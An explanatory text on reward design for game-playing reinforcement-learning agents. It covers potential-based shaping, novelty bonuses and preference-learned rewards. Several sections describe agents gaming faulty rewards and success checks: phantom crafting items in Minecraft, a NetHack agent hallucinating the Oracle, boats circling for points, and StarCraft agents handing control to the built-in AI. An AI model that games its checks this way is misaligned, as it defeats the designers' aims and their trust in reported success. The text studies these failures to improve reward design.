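### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a repair that needs no record of earlier payments. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the game's ordinary reward plus

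$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses about as much by moving back. In the log example, the potential is the number of logs the agent is carrying, and $\gamma$ is 0.999.

| What the agent does | Logs before and after | Reward for every pickup | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the log | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Holds it for a step | 1, 1 | 0 | −0.001 |
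| Throws it away | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Waits | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potential-based rewards in the first three rows, discounted to the moment of the pickup, add up to $0.999 - 0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.999^2 \times 1 = 0$, so the agent earns no net reward by repeating the round.

The same cancellation works for any route through the game. Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

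because the potentials in between cancel, as the distances do in the dense version of MineRL's Navigate task. If the agent starts with a log in hand, throws it and has it back 50 steps later, the sum is $0.999^{50} - 1 \approx -0.049$. If it simply holds the log for 50 steps, the sum is also −0.049, so throwing the log has no advantage. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero (provided the potentials have some upper limit), and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can collect more of it than another.

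Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, shows what goes wrong without the minus sign. A bicycle loses 1 on every move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Riding forward and then back earns $(-1+3) + (-1) = 1$, so a bicycle that never arrives can earn more than one that does. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With potentials, the move back in Klassen's example loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

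### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward does not change the set of optimal policies, which are those that earn the highest possible return.

The proof compares the values of actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the added reward, this becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

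The potential depends only on the state, so it shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount. If cutting a tree is worth 5, walking on is worth 3 and the potential is 2, the new values are 3 and 1, and cutting the tree is still better. Klassen points out that the same equation holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy whose return is slightly below the best therefore stays below it by the same amount.

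Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some of these bonuses are still harmless in particular games, such as a reward for each log cut in a game where the agent can't put logs down. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to the reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a given task.

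The usual milestone lists in Minecraft are far from potential-based shaping. Suppose that the true goal is a diamond and the potential is the number of milestones reached so far. The theorem's guarantee holds only if the potential is zero once the episode is over, so the agent loses on the last step what it gained along the way. An agent that reaches eight milestones and then stops therefore ends with a total shaping reward of zero, whereas under Dreamer's list it keeps a return of 8. With potential-based shaping, an agent that takes an iron pickaxe from a village chest misses the rewards for ore and ingots, but it also loses less at the end, so the shortcut doesn't reduce its total reward.

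Leaving out the final repayment is an easy mistake. Another is to drop the $\gamma$ from the formula and reward the plain change in potential, as Crafter does with health. The difference between the two versions is

$$\big(\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) - \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

which amounts to a small extra reward on every step for being in a state with high potential. At full health in Crafter and a discount factor of 0.997, it is $0.003 \times 0.9 = 0.0027$ per step. That is a tiny survival bonus, which probably does no harm in Crafter, but with a large potential it could make an agent hold on to its logs instead of crafting with them.

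The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent will learn, or whether it will find an optimal policy at all. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its first estimates of value. The agent corrects these estimates through experience, and bad potentials leave it more to unlearn. For example, if the potential is the number of logs the agent holds, crafting planks looks like a loss because it uses up a log. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it could delay the first crafting table.

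Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate of the return that a good policy would get. One of their test tasks has the same shape as a technology tree: the agent loses 1 per step and has to collect four numbered flags in order before it reaches the goal. Their potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a guess at the number of steps the whole task takes. If $t$ is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. The state has to include which flags the agent has collected, so this version needs a memory too.

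The benefit can be modest in larger systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that the potential-based version speeds up learning only marginally. However, changing the size of the potential-based rewards affected the results much less, so they need somewhat less tuning.

The theorem preserves the optimal policies of the designer's original reward, so if that reward has a fault, every policy that best exploits it is still optimal after shaping.

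### Phantom items in Minecraft

One such fault is a test that passes when nothing has happened. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the development of VPT. Minecraft has a recipe book, a menur in which the player clicks on an item and the game lays out its ingredients. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the ingredients were in place, the item appeared in its inventory without using any materials. The agent couldn't place the item or craft with it, and the game didn't register a crafting event. The agent still got the reward because the reward code checked the inventory.

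Limiting repeat rewards makes this worse. VPT's reward list gives 1 for the first crafting table and nothing for a second. Once a phantom table has used up that reward, a real table earns nothing by itself and is valuable only for the tools the agent could make with it later. An agent that has never made a wooden pickaxe hasn't experienced that value.

Dharna and colleagues write that the VPT researchers suspected this was the main reason reinforcement learning from the pretrained model failed. They also write that the agent didn't even learn what it needed to make a pickaxe. This contradicts Baker and colleagues' 2022 paper, in which the same kind of agent got as far as iron ore and furnaces before failing at smelting.

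The rules of Minecraft settle part of the disagreement. Players can't craft iron ore from the recipe book, and a block of it yields nothing unless they break it with a stone pickaxe or better. The agent in the published run regularly collected iron ore, so it must have had working pickaxes. It could have found one in a village chest now and then, but hardly often enough, so it must have learned to make them. The statement in *AI Finds A Way* therefore can't be right about that run.

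The story could be right about an earlier run. Researchers often find and fix a fault like this before the experiments they publish, and Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the story probably has a sound source. Alternatively, the agent in the published run may have made real pickaxes but phantom furnaces. It would then have earned the reward for a furnace without having one to smelt in, which fits the point where it got stuck. Baker and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the model's low chance of smelting even with the right materials, and their account of these experiments doesn't mention the recipe book. We can't choose between these explanations without the original recordings.

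The published rewards limit how serious the problem could have been. A diamond pickaxe earns 8 each time, with no limit on repeats, so an agent that could create any item at will would have earned far more than the roughly 13 this agent reached. By default, Minecraft shows a recipe only after the player has obtained one of its main ingredients, which may have kept the most valuable items out of reach.

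The designer could have closed the loophole by rewarding the agent for crafting an item instead of for having it in the inventory. But the agent would then get no reward for a pickaxe it found in a chest, so the designer would have to decide whether finding one should earn the reward.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The NetHack Learning Environment includes a task in which the agent has to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Before *Motif*, no agent had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues combined the task's own reward with the one based on a language model's preferences, and their agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%, but the original paper and one of its lead authors both put it at 30%.)

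Then the researchers found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a random creature that keeps changing. The agent then let a monster come close and didn't fight back until the monster looked like the Oracle, at which point the task counted as complete.

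This worked because the task's code tests for success by checking whether the Oracle's symbol is in a square next to the agent's, as D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. The code reads the map as the player sees it, including any hallucinations, and doesn't check the game engine's record of which monster is really there.

A rough calculation shows that the agent is more likely to get the reward if it leaves the monster alive. If the monster's appearance changes every turn and each of 400 creatures is equally likely, a monster that stays beside the agent for 200 turns looks like the Oracle at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/400)^{200} \approx 0.39$. If the agent kills it after five turns, the probability is about 0.01. The agent therefore had to unlearn its habit of attacking whatever came near.

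The researchers compared several versions of the training:

| Training reward | Test for success | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Original | Nothing useful; it never succeeded |
| Language model's reward only | Original | To play carefully, without finding the Oracle |
| Both | Original | To hallucinate the Oracle |
| Both, with the language model's instructions reworded | Original | To go down and find the real Oracle |
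| Both | Also requires that the agent isn't hallucinating | To find the real Oracle, but less often |

The agent did not learn the trick when it trained on either reward alone. The task reward came too rarely to teach it anything, and the language model's reward taught it to survive but gave it no reason to stand next to the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call the result of combining the two "misalignment by composition". Despite what the name suggests, the task reward was faulty from the start, and the language model's reward gave the agent the skills to exploit it.

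The reworded instructions meant almost the same as the originals, yet the agent learned the intended solution. A designer who had used the second wording might never have noticed the faulty test.

An agent that practises inside a world model can also exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs in a learned imitation of the shooting game Doom. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, or made fireballs fizzle out as they formed. Such a policy fails in the real game, where these movements don't have that effect. Dreamer 4 runs the same risk because its agent trains on predicted frames and rewards, although a penalty for departing from human behaviour reduces the risk.

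### Points in place of progress

A reward can also go wrong when the code does exactly what the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Clark and Amodei trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

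This is a reward loop too. DeepMind (2020) uses it to illustrate shaping rewards that aren't potential-based, with the targets as the added reward and finishing the race as the real one. The designers did want the agent to finish, but it had no separate reward for finishing. If the researchers had kept the score and added a potential-based reward for progress along the course, the theorem would have guaranteed that circling in the lagoon remained at least as good as before. They needed to replace the score, for example with a reward for finishing quickly.

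NetHack's score has a similar weakness, because an agent can earn points without getting any closer to the amulet. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Agents can also earn a few points by killing the pet that accompanies the player from the start, and a live pet kills monsters that the agent could have earned points for killing. Few human players would kill such a useful companion for so little, but the score doesn't account for the pet's usefulness. Agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. With the language model's reward, the figure was 33.4%, though it varied a lot between runs, and those agents also scored higher.

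Agents that seek novelty can get stuck in a similar way. For example, the Pokémon Red agent described in the next section stood watching animated flowers.

### Whether stronger agents find more faults

The Oracle case suggests that more capable agents are more likely to get the reward without doing the task. An agent trained only on the task reward was too weak to survive until it met a yellow mold. Agents also completed the original task much more consistently when their reward was based on a language model with 70 billion parameters rather than 7 or 13 billion. Since the successes with the original instructions came almost entirely from hallucination, the larger model probably produced more reward hacking, although Klissarov and colleagues don't break down the successes by method for each size.

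More controlled evidence comes from outside open-ended games. Researchers wrote deliberately faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar treatment, and for an Atari game, and separately measured what they wanted the agents to achieve. They then varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward while doing worse on the real aim, and in some cases performance on that aim dropped suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability. In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of the cars, while the aim was short journeys. The larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway kept moving fast.

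Dharna and colleagues conclude that better optimisers will get around more of the limits that designers rely on. Their collection can't show how common this is, because they asked researchers for surprising stories, which leaves out agents that did as intended. Some of the stories involve very little skill. In early StarCraft II experiments, agents left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well for them. The reward went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play.

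The opposite happened with the phantom crafting tables. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from VPT's early-game model avoided the trap, although it was the better player. They suggest that it had learned proper crafting from videos of the first minutes of play. Once it could use a real table, it could earn far more that way than from a phantom one. Of the 40 points in one complete pass through VPT's list, 36 are for items that normally require a crafting table. A phantom table earns 1 point and doesn't lead to any of those items. Nobody has tested this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the point values.

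These cases are compatible, because greater skill can raise the return from the intended behaviour as well as from the exploit. The outcome depends on which return is higher at the agent's current skill level. A phantom table gives a reward once and blocks everything after it, so an agent stops benefiting from it as soon as it can make tools. In the boat race, circling scores more than finishing the course can, so a perfect player trained on that score would still circle. The Oracle task gives the same reward for the real Oracle and the hallucinated one. An agent that can survive on the first level but not further down does better with the mold, while one that could fight its way to the Oracle quickly would have no reason to wait for a mold to appear.

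## Rewards for novelty

In a novelty reward system, the training program records what the agent has already encountered and rewards it for encountering anything new. This removes the need for a milestone list, which can reward only what its designer thought of. Novelty rewards are intrinsic, meaning they are computed from the agent's own experience, so much the same code can run in Minecraft, NetHack or Pokémon Red.

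An agent can train on novelty alone, but researchers usually add it to a reward from the game. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \eta_t\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^e$ is the game reward, such as a milestone, $r^i$ is the novelty reward, and $\eta$ is a weight that the researcher chooses. At a weight of 0.01, an agent needs a hundred discoveries worth 1 each to match one milestone worth 1. The weight can shrink during training, so that the agent explores early and ends up pursuing only the game reward. If the weight doesn't shrink and the novelty never runs out, the novelty reward can change which policy is best. The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't rule this out. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*,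 tested two popular novelty rewards and pointed out that neither is potential-based.

### Counting visits

The oldest rule counts how often the agent has been in each state and makes the reward smaller each time:

$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the current one. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The total still grows without limit, since $n$ visits to one state earn roughly $2\sqrt{n}$. An agent that returns to the same spot 10,000 times collects about 199. (The total under *Motif*'s rule for repeated messages, by contrast, has an upper limit.)

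Exact counts are useless for Minecraft images, because turning the camera slightly produces an image the agent has never seen. Every count is then 1, and every step earns the same reward. One way out is to count something coarser, such as the agent's position. Another is a pseudo-count, a method by Bellemare and colleagues that Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use in one of their examples. A model assigns the image a probability $\rho$, trains on it once, and then assigns it a new probability $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is

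$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If training on an image once raises the probability the model assigns it from 1% to 2%, the model learned a lot from it, and the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only from 1% to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, even if that exact image has never appeared before.

### Prediction error

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with the error of a neural network. It comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) and uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a short list of meaningless numbers. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent meets and learns to output the same numbers. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) writes the reward as half the squared distance between the two outputs:

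$$r^{i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{g}(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the target turns the first view of a cave into (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.5). The reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5$. After some training on cave images, the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.2) and the reward falls to 0.01. The reward also falls for caves that look similar, whereas a reward based on exact counts would not.

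Other methods predict what will happen next in the game. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), for example, learns a model of the environment and rewards the agent where the model's predictions are wrong.

### Information gain

A prediction can be wrong because the agent hasn't learned a rule yet, or because the outcome is random. Information gain rewards only learning. The agent starts with a probability $q$ for each possible way the world might work, updates it to $p$ after an observation, and earns

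$$r^{i} = \sum_{Q} p(Q)\,\log_2 \frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible worlds $Q$. For example, an agent might think it equally likely that saplings do or don't grow into trees. When it sees one grow, the probability of the correct answer goes from 0.5 to 1 and the agent earns $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A second sapling earns nothing. A fair coin also earns nothing if the agent already knows that it is fair. Under a reward for surprise, by contrast, every toss would earn $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit for ever.

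But nobody can list every way Minecraft might work and attach a probability to each, so practical versions are approximations. To measure play in Crafter, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) assumes that $N$ tries of an action in a state yield $\ln(1+N)$ of information in total. The first try then adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, so the measure again depends only on how many times the action has been tried in that state.

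### Distance to stored screens

The remaining approach compares the current screen with a collection of earlier ones. In *GameBoyWorlds*, by Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), the program multiplies the pixels of each screen by a fixed random matrix to get a shorter list of numbers $z$. The reward is

$$r^{i} = 1 - \max_i\, \mathrm{sim}(z, z_i)$$

where $z_i$ are the stored screens and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the closest stored screen has a similarity of 0.97, the agent earns 0.03.

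Ashok and colleagues reset the collection at the start of every episode, so the rule stays the same throughout training. The agents often learned a single route to one very unfamiliar screen, such as the entrance to a new map. To find more, the researchers trained several generations of agents and started each collection with the screens that earlier generations had seen.

### The Pokémon Red agent that watched flowers

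In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Peter Whidden describes using a simpler form of this reward for an agent in Pokémon Red. The program shrank each screen and searched its stored screens for the nearest matches. If none was within a set distance, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen.

At first this worked well. The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about.

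Each combination of these movements could count as a new screen. In a hypothetical scene where the water has eight frames, the flowers have four, and three characters can each stand on 20 squares, there are $8 \times 4 \times 20^3 = 256{,}000$ possible pictures of the same place. The agent could collect rewards for these pictures far more easily than it could travel to the next town.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. A suitable threshold can separate animated flowers from a new street because the flowers change only a small part of the picture, while the street changes most of it. But a high threshold could miss small changes that matter, such as a few different words in a dialogue box.

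### From screens to positions and events

Whidden later replaced the screen comparison with a reward for reaching new map coordinates in the second version of the code, which PWhiddy publishes as *PokemonRedExperiments*. According to its documentation, this version trains faster, needs less memory and reaches Cerulean City, the site of the second gym. The agent can't earn this reward by watching flowers, because its coordinates don't change while it does so.

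*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, studies a similar design on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent earns 0.005 for each new coordinate it visits in an episode and 2 for each event, such as winning a trainer battle or advancing the story. It also earns rewards for healing and for its Pokémon's levels. Its input includes a small map of the visited coordinates around it, so it can tell which steps will earn a reward.

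They also trained agents without the coordinate reward and with ten times as much of it, and recorded 30 games by skilled people:

| Player | Coordinates visited | Milestones reached, out of 7 | Beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no coordinate reward | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent, 0.005 per coordinate | 4,275 | 4.2 | 99% |
| Agent, 0.05 per coordinate | 3,284 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Skilled people | 1,997 | 7 | 100% |

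Without a reward for visiting new coordinates, the agent hardly left its starting point, although every event still earned a reward of 2. With the standard coordinate reward, one event is worth as much as 400 new coordinates. When that reward was ten times larger, an event was worth only 40, and the agents avoided battles and menus because these used up steps they could spend walking. They still covered less ground than the standard agents, probably because completing events opens new areas and each one adds 2,048 steps to the episode. People reached every milestone while visiting less than half as many coordinates as the standard agent, so after a certain point more coverage doesn't mean more progress.

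The reward for healing also caused problems. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats almost endlessly, because Bulbasaur has a move that drains its opponent's health to restore its own. They healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City.

The effect of a position reward also depends on how it defines "new". *PokeRL* (2026) lists a reward of 1.0 for moving to a new tile and a separate 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time. If "new" in the first rule only means different from the last tile, an agent earns 1.0 per step by walking back and forth. The penalties for loops and similar behaviour range from 0.02 to 0.2, too small to cancel that reward on their own.

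None of the agents that Pleines and colleagues trained got past a small tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, a player has to obtain a Pokémon that can learn Cut, find the item that teaches it, use the item from a menu, and then use Cut in front of the tree. The agent may reach new coordinates while finding the item, but using the menus earns no position reward until the tree is gone.

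*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), a March post by another system's developers, reports that the system finished the whole game. A reader objected that the reward seemed to include knowledge of the game for some critical areas. This would be consistent with the tree problem, where a general reward for new places helps little.

### Endless random novelty

Researchers know the flower problem as the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows random static. An agent that seeks unfamiliar images can sit in front of it indefinitely. The four rules respond differently:

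| Reward | Familiar, unchanging room | Television showing random static |
|---|---|---|
| Exact image counts | Shrinks with each visit | Stays at its maximum, because no image repeats |
| RND | Falls towards zero | Stays high until the predictor can handle static in general |
| Information gain | Zero once there is nothing left to learn | Zero once the agent knows that the static is random |
| Distance to stored screens | Zero | Depends on how much the images differ |

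Minecraft has its own version, since an agent can produce an endless supply of different images by moving the camera.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the flower-watching to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that observes raw pixels. Changing any one of them might help. Whidden's reward uses coordinates instead of pixels, but someone has to know where the game stores the player's position and decide that position is what matters.

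Learned features are a more general remedy. A network learns to predict from two consecutive observations which action the agent took between them. To do this, it needs to represent things that the agent's actions affect, but it can ignore drifting clouds or rippling water. The program then measures novelty in the network's internal representation instead of in pixels. This doesn't help if the agent has the remote control to a television, because changing the channel is an effect of its own action.

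Viteri and colleagues built a small example with this property. A machine has an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes, inspection and play. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display turns off. In play mode, the display stays on, and the agent can change its digits by pressing buttons while its colours vary at random. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

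An agent learns strictly more by inspecting than by playing, but all the policies that maximise reward for surprise choose to play. The best policies also choose to play under a reward for being able to influence future observations, and under a count-based reward if the run lasts at least 64 steps. These results assume perfect optimisation, so the failure isn't due to too little training. Some forms of information-gain reward can also favour worse exploration. But if the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and the researcher adds up the gains without discounting, better exploration always receives more reward.

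### Comparing novelty with human play

One way to check whether a novelty reward encourages sensible exploration is to see whether it is high for agents that play like people. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) made this comparison in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, using recorded play instead of training a new agent for each measure. They used seven agents: a random agent, an agent that did nothing, a PPO agent trained on the game's reward, and RND and ICM agents, each trained both with and without that reward. All seven played Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge on the Atari, and all but the two ICM agents also did a tree-chopping task in Minecraft.

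They shrank every frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that similar frames counted as the same image, and calculated three measures:

- **Input entropy** is $-\sum_i X_i \ln X_i$, where $X_i$ is the share of frames that show image $i$. It is 0 if the agent always sees one image and 1.39 if it sees four equally often.
- **Information gain** is $H[\text{belief before}] - H[\text{belief after}]$, where $H$ measures uncertainty and the belief concerns which image follows each combination of image and action.
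- **Empowerment** is $H[a \mid x] - H[a \mid x, x']$, which is how much the next image $x'$ reveals about the action $a$ taken at image $x$. If an agent goes left or right equally often and the results always look different, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a wall blocks both ways and nothing changes, it is 0.

Human similarity was the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Across the 26 combinations of agent and game, the correlations were as follows:

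| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |

Input entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated more strongly with similarity to human behavior than with task reward. The first two also predicted that similarity better than task reward did, while empowerment predicted it about as well as task reward did.

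These figures don't show that training an agent on input entropy would make it play like a person. Human similarity compares the images that players saw, not their actions. The agents that did nothing had the lowest human similarity and input entropy in every game, which probably raises the correlation between the two measures. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, at 16.2 against 14.8 for RND without task reward. Matusch and colleagues suggest that this came from moving the camera.

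Lidayan and colleagues later compared adults, children and agents in Crafter by how many achievements they unlocked. The people played for up to 20 minutes without instructions or a visible score. Those who made more progress had higher entropy (a measure of variety) and empowerment (a measure of control), but not consistently higher information gain. A player can score high on information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest rewarding entropy early in exploration and empowerment later, though they didn't train an agent that way.

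### Whether a bonus beats plain training

Matthews and colleagues added three novelty bonuses, RND, ICM and E3B, to PPO in Craftax and trained for a billion steps. E3B rewards observations whose learned features are far from those of earlier observations in the same episode. None of the bonuses improved the return, and E3B clearly lowered it.

A newer comparison gives the same picture. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports these average returns as a share of the maximum:

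| Training | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with RND | 9.62% | 11.68% |

RND adds 0.02 percentage points when used with the entropy bonus, far less than the variation between runs. Cornelisse's PPO agent reached 71% with a larger network and much more training.

There is less evidence from the other games. In NetHack, monks trained on the Scout task, which rewards uncovering new squares, scored lower than those trained on the score. In the Minecraft task that Matusch and colleagues used, RND without task reward collected 0.0013 reward per step, compared with 0.0012 for both PPO and random actions. None of the agents had learned much after only 12 million frames, so this is weak evidence about how they would compare after longer training.

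Matthews and colleagues think the Craftax achievements already provide enough reward to learn from, and that the bonus distracts the agent. A controlled experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues supports this explanation. Their agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path resets its position. They kept the game the same and changed the reward. They tried E3B and NovelD, which rewards an increase in RND's error when the agent meets an observation for the first time in the episode. These are the success rates for a network called RetNet, which can remember earlier steps:

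| Game reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| The same, with a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.1 for each bit of progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |

The bonuses helped a lot when the game reward was rare or discouraged exploring. When the reward already guided the agent along the path, E3B made the agent perform worse and NovelD made little difference. E3B also hurt an agent without memory, which fell from 6% to 0% under the success-only reward because it visited new squares but couldn't remember which ones were safe. A Minecraft agent rewarded only for a diamond is closer to the first row of the table, and one rewarded for a full list of milestones is closer to the last.

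A novelty bonus can also change what an agent does without raising its return. In the Craftax experiments, E3B was the best method at getting the agent to eat a ripe plant, perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter. The strongest PPO agent ignored this achievement. However, the agent would get the same novelty reward for an equally unfamiliar view of a wall.

Ashok and colleagues conclude that curiosity alone isn't enough to finish Game Boy games, and use it only as a search tool. They had a model that understands images and text pick out the useful episodes from the most novel ones and write a guide to each game. With the guides, an AI player completed up to 22% more tasks in some games, but in the worst case its performance fell by 30%.

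## Rewards learned from people, videos and language models

A novelty reward can be as high for an unfamiliar heap of dirt as for a haunted house, though any Minecraft player could tell them apart. When nobody can write a test for a goal, researchers can try to turn this kind of judgment into a reward. The judgment may come from a person, a network trained on videos or a language model. People are usually the most reliable judges, but they are too slow to watch every attempt an agent makes, so a network or a piece of code has to replace them during training. The agent then learns to maximize the rewards this substitute gives, including those it gives by mistake.

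### From a choice to a number

It is hard to say whether a waterfall deserves a 6 or a 7, and two people would probably use the scale differently. Saying which of two waterfalls is better is much easier. A researcher can therefore show a judge two recordings, A and B, and ask for a choice. The choices become training data for a reward model, a network that outputs a number $R$ for each recording. The model predicts that the judge will prefer A with probability

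$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

which is the logistic function of $R(A)-R(B)$. If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 3 it is 95%.

Suppose the model gives A 1.0 and B 0.2, so it predicts that the judge will choose A with probability 0.69. The judge chooses B because the waterfall in A has flooded a farm. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which here is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. (If the judge had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.37.) The slope of this loss is 0.69 with respect to $R(A)$ and −0.69 with respect to $R(B)$. With a step size of 0.5, $R(A)$ falls to about 0.66, $R(B)$ rises to about 0.54, and the predicted probability of choosing A drops to 0.53. A real update changes the network's weights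 instead of these two numbers, so it also changes the scores of similar recordings, which is how a few thousand choices can produce a reward for situations that no judge has seen.

The difference between two learned rewards measures how consistently people agree on which option is better, rather than how much better they think it is. If three judges in four prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, whether A is a little better or a lot better.

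The choices also determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every $R$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, but if the agent can die or finish early, it would push the agent to prolong the episode, as a survival bonus does. The researcher has to choose the zero point some other way.

To train an agent, the model also has to score individual steps. The usual solution is to define $R(A)$ as the sum of the scores of the steps in A and give the agent each step's score as its reward.

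### BASALT, a competition without a reward function

The organisers of the MineRL competitions ran a separate contest, BASALT, in 2021 and 2022 for goals that are hard to test. It gave teams four Minecraft tasks described in English, with no reward function.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave | 1 minute |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a waterfall, then photograph it | 1 minute 24 seconds |
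| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it | 2 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without damaging the village | 6 minutes 31 seconds |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view at the moment it ends the episode counts as the photograph.

The organisers of the 2021 contest explained on its host website, AIcrowd, what teams could use instead of a reward. Each task came with recordings of 40 to 80 human attempts. Teams could use a total of up to four days of training and ten hours of human feedback across the four tasks. They weren't allowed to read the game's internal records, which ruled out rewards such as the distance to the nearest tree.

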